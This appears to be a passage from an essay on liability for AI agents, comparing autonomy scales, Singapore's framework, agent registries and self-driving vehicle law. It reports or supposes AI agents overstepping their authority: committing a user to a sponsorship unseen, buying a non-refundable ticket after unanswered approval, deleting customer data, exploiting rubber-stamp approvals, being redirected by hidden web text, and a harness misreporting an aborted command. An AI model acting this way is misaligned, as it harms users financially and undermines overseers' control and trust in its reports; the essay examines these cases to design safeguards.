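| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential step signed off |
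| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

A very capable agent can therefore be at Level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions, while a simple one, such as a program that runs calculations in the background all day, can be at Level 5. Interface's scale differs because it also counts how much the agent can do and reach.

The word "operator" has no legal meaning in this scheme. If a court adopted the scheme's definition, users would stop being operators at Level 2, when they are still doing half the work.

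Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", with which an independent body would confirm the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. A new tool or environment would require renewal. Feng and colleagues do not say who should pay when an agent causes harm, but a certificate could still help a court. If a developer had an agent certified at Level 4 and the agent then made consequential decisions without asking, the developer would have broken something like the promise that a car's automation level represents.

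The tests are harder to design than the certificate. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Peter Cihon and colleagues tried rating agents by inspecting their code, which avoids running a risky agent. Feng and colleagues reply that code does not show how the agent and its user interact. They would first run the agent on a set of tasks without human help, then add approvals, advice and closer collaboration in successive rounds until it succeeds often enough. The human involvement it needed would determine its autonomy level.

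Even the labels for levels of autonomy are unsettled. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out this scale alongside an older one by Morris and colleagues, on which Interface drew. The older scale calls the AI a "consultant" at Level 2 and a "collaborator" at Level 3, while the newer one calls the user a collaborator at Level 2 and a consultant at Level 3. A contract that allowed "Level 3 agents" without naming the scale would be open to dispute.

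### The role on paper and the role in practice

A role fixed by design describes what the agent lets or requires the user to do, which may differ from what the user actually does. Two employees may both be approvers of the same Level 4 agent, even if one reads every request and the other clicks "approve" while on the phone. The second is in practice an observer. Feng and colleagues recognise the danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" and add that a badly behaved agent might exploit it to get approval for risky actions.

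Car law has good reason to assign the duty to watch based on the car's design, since drivers could otherwise escape the duty by neglecting it. The same rule would still treat a distracted approver as an approver. But users often set an agent's level of autonomy themselves. Users of Claude Code can switch off its permission prompts, and MJ Rathbun's user told it to respond without asking. If the law released users who only observe, these users could release themselves by changing a setting or writing one sentence.

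In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao of Stanford (2026) proposes using the log of instructions, plans and actions as the main evidence of when an agent departed from the job it had been given. In one example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

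Heyneman had authorised the agent to contact people, but it committed him to the sponsorship without showing it to him first. For Yao, the difference between what he authorised and what he never saw matters more than any autonomy level assigned to the agent beforehand, and a single episode can pass through several stages with different people responsible. When an agent changes its own goals or takes unvetted steps without checking with the user, Yao calls this "autonomous drift" and compares it to an employee who leaves the employer's business to pursue something else. Yao would then shift responsibility towards the developer through product liability.

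Yao's method fits the facts of an incident much better than a fixed level does. It is weaker in cases like MJ Rathbun's, because it treats missing confirmation steps as the sign of drift, and a user who tells an agent not to ask has removed those steps. A court would have to count that instruction against the user. And because the log matters only after the harm, an overseer cannot use the method to learn in advance how closely she has to watch the agent.

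### Singapore leaves responsibility with the deployer

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) uses nearly the same roles, but at every level it holds both the deploying organisation and its human overseers responsible for what an agent does. Citing the user-role levels, it distinguishes agents that propose, collaborate, seek approval at critical steps or merely let a human observe. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published the framework in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

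More autonomy here means a greater likelihood of error, and so requires more precautions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts Feng's levels and also requires stricter controls at higher levels. Neither lets a deployer reduce its responsibility by choosing a more autonomous agent, which largely answers the careless-deployment objection.

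IMDA tells organisations to require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and to check that reviewers properly assess what they approve. A reviewer who almost never rejects anything may be rubber-stamping, and very quick responses may be a sign of fatigue, though neither proves carelessness. If nobody is available to approve an action, it should be refused by default.

The software company Dayos shows how this can work. It scored its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review each step:

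- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- About 30%, such as failed connections between systems, go to the agent for diagnosis, but an engineer must approve the fix.
- The remaining 10%, such as security changes, are off limits to the agent.

Dayos thus lets people stop watching where mistakes are cheap and reversible, without pretending that the agent has taken over responsibility for them.

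Following Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is not a liability statute. "Accountable" may mean having to explain a decision to a manager or having to pay a victim, and IMDA does not divide responsibility for paying victims between an employer and an employee. Lena could be accountable for twelve agents she did not choose. The framework is aimed at organisations, so it is less useful to a stranger harmed by a consumer's agent.

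### Registering a responsible person

No one can hold a deployer responsible without first identifying it. IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and that the organisation keep a central list of its agents. This helps an employer trace its own agents, but it would not have helped Shambaugh, who was outside any such organisation.

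In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed a public scheme called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent registry would list each AI system as a "legal object" linked to one or more identified legal persons (humans or bodies such as companies). Each agent would have machine-readable legal terms attached. Software would check the agent's actions against those terms as it worked, and its authority could be revoked. Existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

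A registry would link an agent to a named person, roughly as a number plate links a car to its owner. It would have given Shambaugh a name, which may be the most valuable thing a victim of an anonymous agent could get, but it would not settle whether that person had to pay. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for deployers "a live legal question" and argue that imposing it without a way to manage and insure the risk would discourage people from using agents at all.

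A person who wants to avoid responsibility can leave an agent unregistered, or register it to a company with no money. Websites could refuse unregistered agents, but Amazon's trouble with Perplexity suggests that agents are hard to recognise when their suppliers do not label them. Compulsory insurance, as with cars, is needed to deal with companies that cannot pay. The scheme is untested, and its proposers list empirical validation among their open questions.

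### One wrong answer under five proposals

Suppose Lena now works for an online bicycle shop and oversees an agent that answers customers' questions. The agent tells a customer that any charger is safe, and the resulting fire injures the customer's flatmate. Consider two versions of this case, one in which Lena approved the answer without reading it and another in which the shop had set up the agent to reply without human approval.

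| Proposal | Lena approved the answer | The agent replied without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Interface's levels | The user if the agent is at Level 3, on the main text; increasingly the developer at Level 4 | More the developer, but also the user if deploying the agent was careless |
| User-role levels | No liability rule; Lena's role was approver | No liability rule; Lena's role was observer |
| Yao's interaction log | The approval is evidence against the shop | The developer if the agent drifted; less clearly so if safety questions were part of its job |
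| Singapore's framework | The shop, and Lena for her oversight | The shop, and Lena for whatever oversight it assigned her |
| Agent registration | The registered person, probably the shop, is easy to find; other law decides liability | The same |

Interface's proposal divides everyone into developers and users, which leaves Lena's position unclear. She presses the button, but the shop chose the agent, decided whether it should ask for approval, and earns the money. If Lena were the user, she would have the duty of careful deployment even though she deployed nothing. The proposal makes sense only if the shop is the user and Lena's liability depends on what she personally did wrong.

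The flatmate may care more about being paid than about any of this. ARI, a US advocacy group, compares ordinary liability with two alternatives in its *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025). One gives companies immunity in return for measures meant to prevent harm, such as outside audits and disclosure. The other compensates victims through a no-fault scheme. If lawmakers granted the immunity without the compensation scheme, the flatmate might have nobody to claim from.

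## The vehicle conditions applied to two AI agents

Most of the proposals for AI agents start from how autonomous an agent is or what role its user plays. Under vehicle laws, a driver may instead look away, or avoid blame, if the machine, the company behind it and the driver meet certain conditions. Those conditions are more useful for judging an agent, because a developer can check most of them before anyone gets hurt.

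### Nine conditions for looking away

No single statute contains the whole list. The British column below describes rules that are not yet in force, and the American column combines rules from Utah and Texas.

| Condition | Germany, Level 3 | UK, user-in-charge | Utah and Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body has judged the system safe unwatched | Yes, through vehicle approval | Yes, the transport secretary | No, companies certify or declare it themselves |
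| Someone has stated its operating limits | Yes, the manufacturer | Yes, in the authorisation | Only through SAE's definitions |
| It is clear when the system is in charge | Yes, the driver activates it | Yes, the authorisation states how it switches on and off | Assumed, since the rule applies while the system is engaged |
| The person need not monitor it | Yes, but they must stay alert enough to take over | Yes | Yes, from Level 3 up |
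| A warning is noticeable and leaves enough time | Yes | Yes | Utah has a request to take over "promptly", with no minimum time |
| The system copes if nobody responds | Yes, through UN Regulation 157 | Yes | Texas requires it of commercial driverless vehicles |
| A named party answers instead | For damages only, the keeper | Yes, the authorised self-driving entity | In Texas the owner or permit holder gets the ticket, at Levels 4 and 5 |
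| Records show who had control | Yes | Under consideration | Texas requires a recording device in commercial driverless vehicles |
| The person has not tampered with it | Yes, and other unintended use also ends the protection | Yes | Not a stated condition |

Germany is stricter about driverless vehicles, such as the shuttles Lena supervised. Under the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, Gesetze im Internet, 1909), the vehicle needs an operating permit, and the authorities must approve the area where it drives. The Library of Congress (2021) translates the definition of that area as "locally and spatially determined public road space". The vehicle must stop itself safely at the edge of the approved area.

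The conditions depend on one another. A ten-second warning is tolerable only because the car can stop if the driver sleeps through it. Drivers can't test the safe stop themselves, so they need someone else to have tested it. A named company and a record of who had control do less to prevent a crash, but without them, excusing the driver could leave nobody accountable for it.

### A shopping agent that treats silence as consent

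This example and the next are invented. Jonas gives a shopping agent his card details and a $500 limit, and asks it to find a concert ticket. It finds a non-refundable $430 seat for a night when he can't go, and sends a request for approval to his phone. He is in a meeting and doesn't answer, so after 60 seconds the agent buys the ticket.

The seller did nothing wrong, and Jonas is probably bound by the sale. The open question is whether he or the agent's supplier should bear the loss.

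The agent's worst failure is how it handles silence. When a Level 3 driver doesn't respond, the car brakes to a halt, which is usually the safest thing it can still do. Jonas's agent took the one step that it could not reverse. It also fails, wholly or partly, on six other conditions:

- **Outside approval:** Nobody independent has judged it safe to leave alone with a payment card.
- **Operating limits:** The $500 limit restricts the price but not the kind of purchase.
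- **Who is in charge:** A request for approval implies that the decision belongs to Jonas. After a minute it passes to the agent without his knowledge.
- **Monitoring:** He need not watch the agent search, but he has to be reachable at every minute of the day. If he looks at his phone once every ten minutes, he will see only about one request in ten before time runs out.
- **Warning:** Sixty seconds is six times the minimum in Regulation 157. But a Level 3 driver is sitting in front of the warning, in a car that checks whether they are available.
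- **A named party:** No company has agreed to answer for the agent's purchases.

The agent may well have kept adequate records, and Jonas did not tamper with it. But if he chose the 60-second rule himself, he agreed in advance to purchases he might never see, and it would be hard to blame the supplier. His case is much stronger if the supplier set that rule by default and mentioned it only on a help page.

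### Making the agent wait

Interface did not specify what an agent's equivalent of a car's takeover alert should be. For a purchase, a good equivalent is a request that stays open until the person replies, and the agent buys nothing in the meantime.

Current technical work mostly supports this. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) examines the programs that turn a language model's text into actions, and lists three ways to handle an unanswered request: refuse after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder. None treats silence as approval. Four of the five programs Joshi tested on this point wait indefinitely. Similarly, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company systems, either ends the action or keeps it on hold when time runs out.

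If the agent waits, the concert may sell out, but Jonas would then lose a chance to go rather than $430. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system pauses only the action that needs approval, and the agent can continue with other tasks. The system saves the exact details of the request so that it later carries out what the person approved. For a ticket, it should also check whether the price or date has changed, and ask again if so.

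The $500 limit needs changing too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent should ask a person if any one of three things is true:

- its estimated chance of success is below a set threshold
- the action is irreversible
- the cost exceeds its spending limit.

Jonas's agent was right to ask because the ticket was non-refundable, even though it cost less than $500. But it should have waited for the answer.

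*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions more finely, into five classes from no effect to irreversible. A pre-approved budget suits the middle one, where a further action can put things right at a known and limited cost. Buying a $500 ticket that Jonas can cancel for $20 belongs there. Buying the non-refundable ticket is irreversible unless he can resell it, and under the paper's suggested policy an agent never takes an irreversible action on its own. That ticket is cheaper, but Jonas could lose the full $430, compared with $20 on the cancellable one. It would therefore make more sense to limit how much he could lose than how much the agent can spend.

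With these changes, the agent would meet most of the conditions for purchases. It would still lack outside approval and a company that has agreed to take responsibility for it. But Jonas would need a legal release much less, because any large loss would come from a purchase he had approved.

### A coding agent with 40 approvals

Lena's employer, a software company, asks her to supervise a coding agent that is tidying up the company's storage. The agent takes 900 actions in six hours, or one every 24 seconds. It shows her 40 of them for approval, and she spends 15 seconds on each, ten minutes in all. One action deletes a customer's data. The agent had permission to change live data, and nobody had made a backup.

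If the deletion was one of the 860 actions Lena did not approve, she had no warning and no realistic chance to step in, like the user of a Level 3 car that fails to brake for a motorcyclist. If it was one of the 40 she approved, she did have a chance, but its value depends on what the request showed her. "Delete customer 4182's records, no backup exists" would be a fair warning, while the name of a script would not.

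| Condition | The agent as it stands | A redesign that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | Only the company has looked at it | An independent assessor tests this agent with these permissions |
| Operating limits | It can change live data that its task does not require | It works on a copy and cannot delete live data |
| Who is in charge | 40 approvals make Lena look responsible for 900 actions | The log marks each action as approved by her or allowed by a rule |
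| Monitoring | She can't follow it, and nothing else would catch a mistake | Software checks every action, and Lena decides only the most serious |
| Warning | She has to work out what a command would do | The request names the customer, the data and any backup, and waits |
| Coping without her | It cannot restore what it deletes | It refuses if she doesn't answer, and restores from a tested backup |
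| A named party | Her employer answers to the customer, but the developer's share is unclear | The contract states who pays for which failures |
| Records | The agent can alter its own log | A separate system keeps the log |
| Tampering | Met, unless Lena loosened the settings | The system logs any change to the settings |

It would be better to show Lena fewer actions. Five decisions at two minutes each would take the same ten minutes and give her time to read. Showing her more would not solve the problem, because reviewing all 900 would take three hours and 45 minutes at 15 seconds each, or 60 hours at the roughly four minutes people spent on each answer in the web-agent experiments.

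*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) would also use Lena's approval record to judge the agent. Its draft framework sorts agents at banks and similar firms into tiers by what the agent does and who or what takes over when it can't continue. In one tier, a person approves every action that matters. An agent qualifies for this tier only if the log shows real review, with reviewers taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting what it proposes. If the log shows reflexive approval, the agent moves to the next tier, where it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure.

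Under this rule, if Lena spent 15 seconds on each of the 40 requests and approved them all, her employer could not claim she was a working safeguard. That wouldn't necessarily excuse Lena, since ten minutes of review in six hours looks careless if reviewing those requests was her main job that day.

The backup needs more care than the table shows, because restoring an old copy can cause a second loss. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of a file or database before any destructive change. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the saved version, which erased the later work every time. Merging the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, the program left the conflict for a person to settle. If Lena's agent deletes the data at 2 p.m. and she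 restores a full copy at 5 p.m., she may erase three hours of the customer's new orders.

### What the log has to show

According to ADAC's *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen*, a German Level 3 car records changes of control, requests to take over and technical faults. An agent's log should cover the same kinds of event. For Lena's agent, it would have to show when each request appeared, its exact content, when she opened it and what she answered. A list of 900 commands with "approved" beside 40 of them would not be enough to tell whether she had fair warning.

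According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers should build logs that record an agent's inputs, actions, results and reasoning, and the plans it rejected. The organisations using the agent should protect those logs from alteration. Many tools do not meet this standard. *Right to History* (2026) points out that the pause function in LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, leaves no verifiable record that a pause happened.

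*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests, checking each action beforehand and keeping a record that reveals tampering added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. At that rate, Lena's 900 actions would take about seven and a half seconds longer over six hours, which is too little to justify leaving out these safeguards.

Joshi's rule is that any action that changes something must be recorded before it starts. If the program then crashes halfway through a deletion, the log shows that the deletion may have happened, and the agent can check before trying again. A log written only afterwards might have no record of the deletion.

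Even a complete log can't prove that Lena read a request, but it can show that she had the chance.

### Pausing before and after an action

Critics of the comparison with cars can point out that a car can stop safely at almost any moment of a journey, whereas an agent's pause is useful only before certain actions. For example, if Jonas's agent pauses after it has paid, the pause does not recover the money.

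The best reply is to require an agent to pause before any action it cannot undo, instead of only requiring that it be able to stop when told. Pausing is usually safer for agents than for cars, because a ticket order can usually wait for hours without harm.

Waiting for an answer isn't always safe. If an agent detects a data leak at night and asks to shut down a server, waiting until morning may do more harm than shutting it down. Hsu and colleagues give the example of card-fraud systems, which must approve or decline a payment within milliseconds and may act only within pre-set rules. In such cases someone has to choose beforehand the least harmful thing for the agent to do if no answer comes, as with a car's safe stop.

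The reply also assumes that the agent can tell which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi listed and rated 536 tools used by agents. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, the reviewed ratings matched the list for only 75 tools. Whether an action is reversible can depend on small details. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

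An agent that has read private data can leak it without appearing to change anything, by visiting a web address that contains the data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent sessions that included 29 identifiable attack actions. A rule requiring approval before any change would have paused 18 of them. A rule that also covered web visits after the agent had read data would have paused all 29, with only nine extra approval requests across 1,209 harmless sessions. They did not test whether a person would then have refused the actions.

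Stopping can be unreliable too. A car would not get approval if it announced a safe stop and kept driving, but one mode of Joshi's own program has a similar fault. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, the program immediately reported that the command had been aborted. In all three trials, the command kept running and finished its work.

Undoing a half-finished series of actions is harder still. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes returning the agent to an earlier point and taking a compensating action for each effect it has already had, such as cancelling a hotel after the flight booking fails. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to undo decisions was the rarest of those it looked for, especially when it meant undoing outside effects such as payments.

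The comparison therefore works well for an agent that makes a few recognisable, serious decisions, such as purchases. It works less well for Lena's agent, because any of its 900 actions could cause harm, and so could a combination of actions that each look harmless. Limiting what such an agent can access is a better safeguard than pauses.

### Users choose the goal

A passenger in an authorised car picks the destination but can't tell the car to speed or ignore red lights. An agent's user decides what it should achieve and often how. If Jonas writes "get me a ticket tonight, whatever it takes, and don't ask", he shapes the agent's conduct in a way no passenger can shape a car's driving. It seems wrong to excuse him just because software carried out his instruction.

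Vehicle law excuses people for how the car drives, but not for everything they decide. In Britain, for example, a user who sets off with a badly secured load still commits an offence. In the same way, an AI agent's user could remain responsible for the goal, the permissions and any instruction to skip a safeguard. The user would be excused only for the agent's mistakes in carrying out a proper instruction. A user who switches off approvals against the supplier's advice would be in much the same position as someone who tampers with a car. This would reduce the worry about careless deployment.

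The line is harder to draw for an agent, because one sentence can contain both the goal and the method. "Tidy up the storage" does not obviously authorise Lena's agent to delete a customer's data, but "delete anything nobody has opened for a year" might. A court would have to ask what a reasonable person would have expected the agent to do with those words. Courts regularly do this with instructions to employees, but Lena could not be sure of the answer in advance. A supplier could reduce the doubt by having the agent list the consequences of an instruction before it starts.

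Somebody else may also set an agent's goal by hiding text in a web page or an email to redirect the agent. In Joshi's design, messages the user typed carry a mark that other text lacks. If a message without the mark sets the agent to work, the agent refuses anything that would need approval, since there may be nobody there to give it. Joshi believes this rule should hold but does not consider it fully tested. If it works, the log could show whether the request for the ticket came from Jonas or from a web page.

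### Agents without fixed limits

Germany can approve a shuttle for particular streets, but it is hard to say what an authority would be approving for a general-purpose agent, which may book a flight and rewrite a database on the same day. Interface concedes that cars work in a "somewhat bounded domain".

Hsu and colleagues have the best answer, which is to set limits for each agent as a particular organisation uses it, instead of for the product in general. Their profile for each agent states four things:

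- how autonomously it works
- the setting, including the task, the data, the customers and the country
- which kinds of action it may and may not take
- what controls surround it.

The same product could then have a profile for drafting reports at one bank but none for moving money. For the setting, Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses in finance. An agent for market research, for example, should refuse any task involving margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money.

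An agent can't detect that a task has drifted outside "market research" as easily as a shuttle can detect the end of a street. Limits on actions are more dependable because software can enforce them. An agent without the password to the payment system can't move money through it, however badly it misinterprets its task. Hsu and colleagues apply this to platforms where employees build their own agents, saying that the software should make forbidden kinds of action unavailable, not merely against the rules.

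A profile's reliability depends on the evidence behind it, which has three levels. At the first, the organisation describes its own agent and runs no tests. At the second, it tests the agent itself, and at the third, a qualified independent assessor does so. Only the third comes close to the outside judgement that vehicle laws require, though the assessor is not a public authority. The profile covers the agent only as the assessor tested it, so a new model, new tools or wider permissions can make the profile invalid. Agents also change much more often than streets do. The framework is still a working draft for one industry.

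These limits would exclude many agents. Lena's employer could have a coding agent assessed for work on copies of its data. Jonas could use a shopping agent that an assessor had tested for refundable purchases up to a fixed loss. Neither could get a general release for an agent with open web access, a payment card and permission to do whatever seemed useful. Vehicle law is at least as strict, since neither Germany nor Britain will approve a car merely because its maker says it can drive anywhere.
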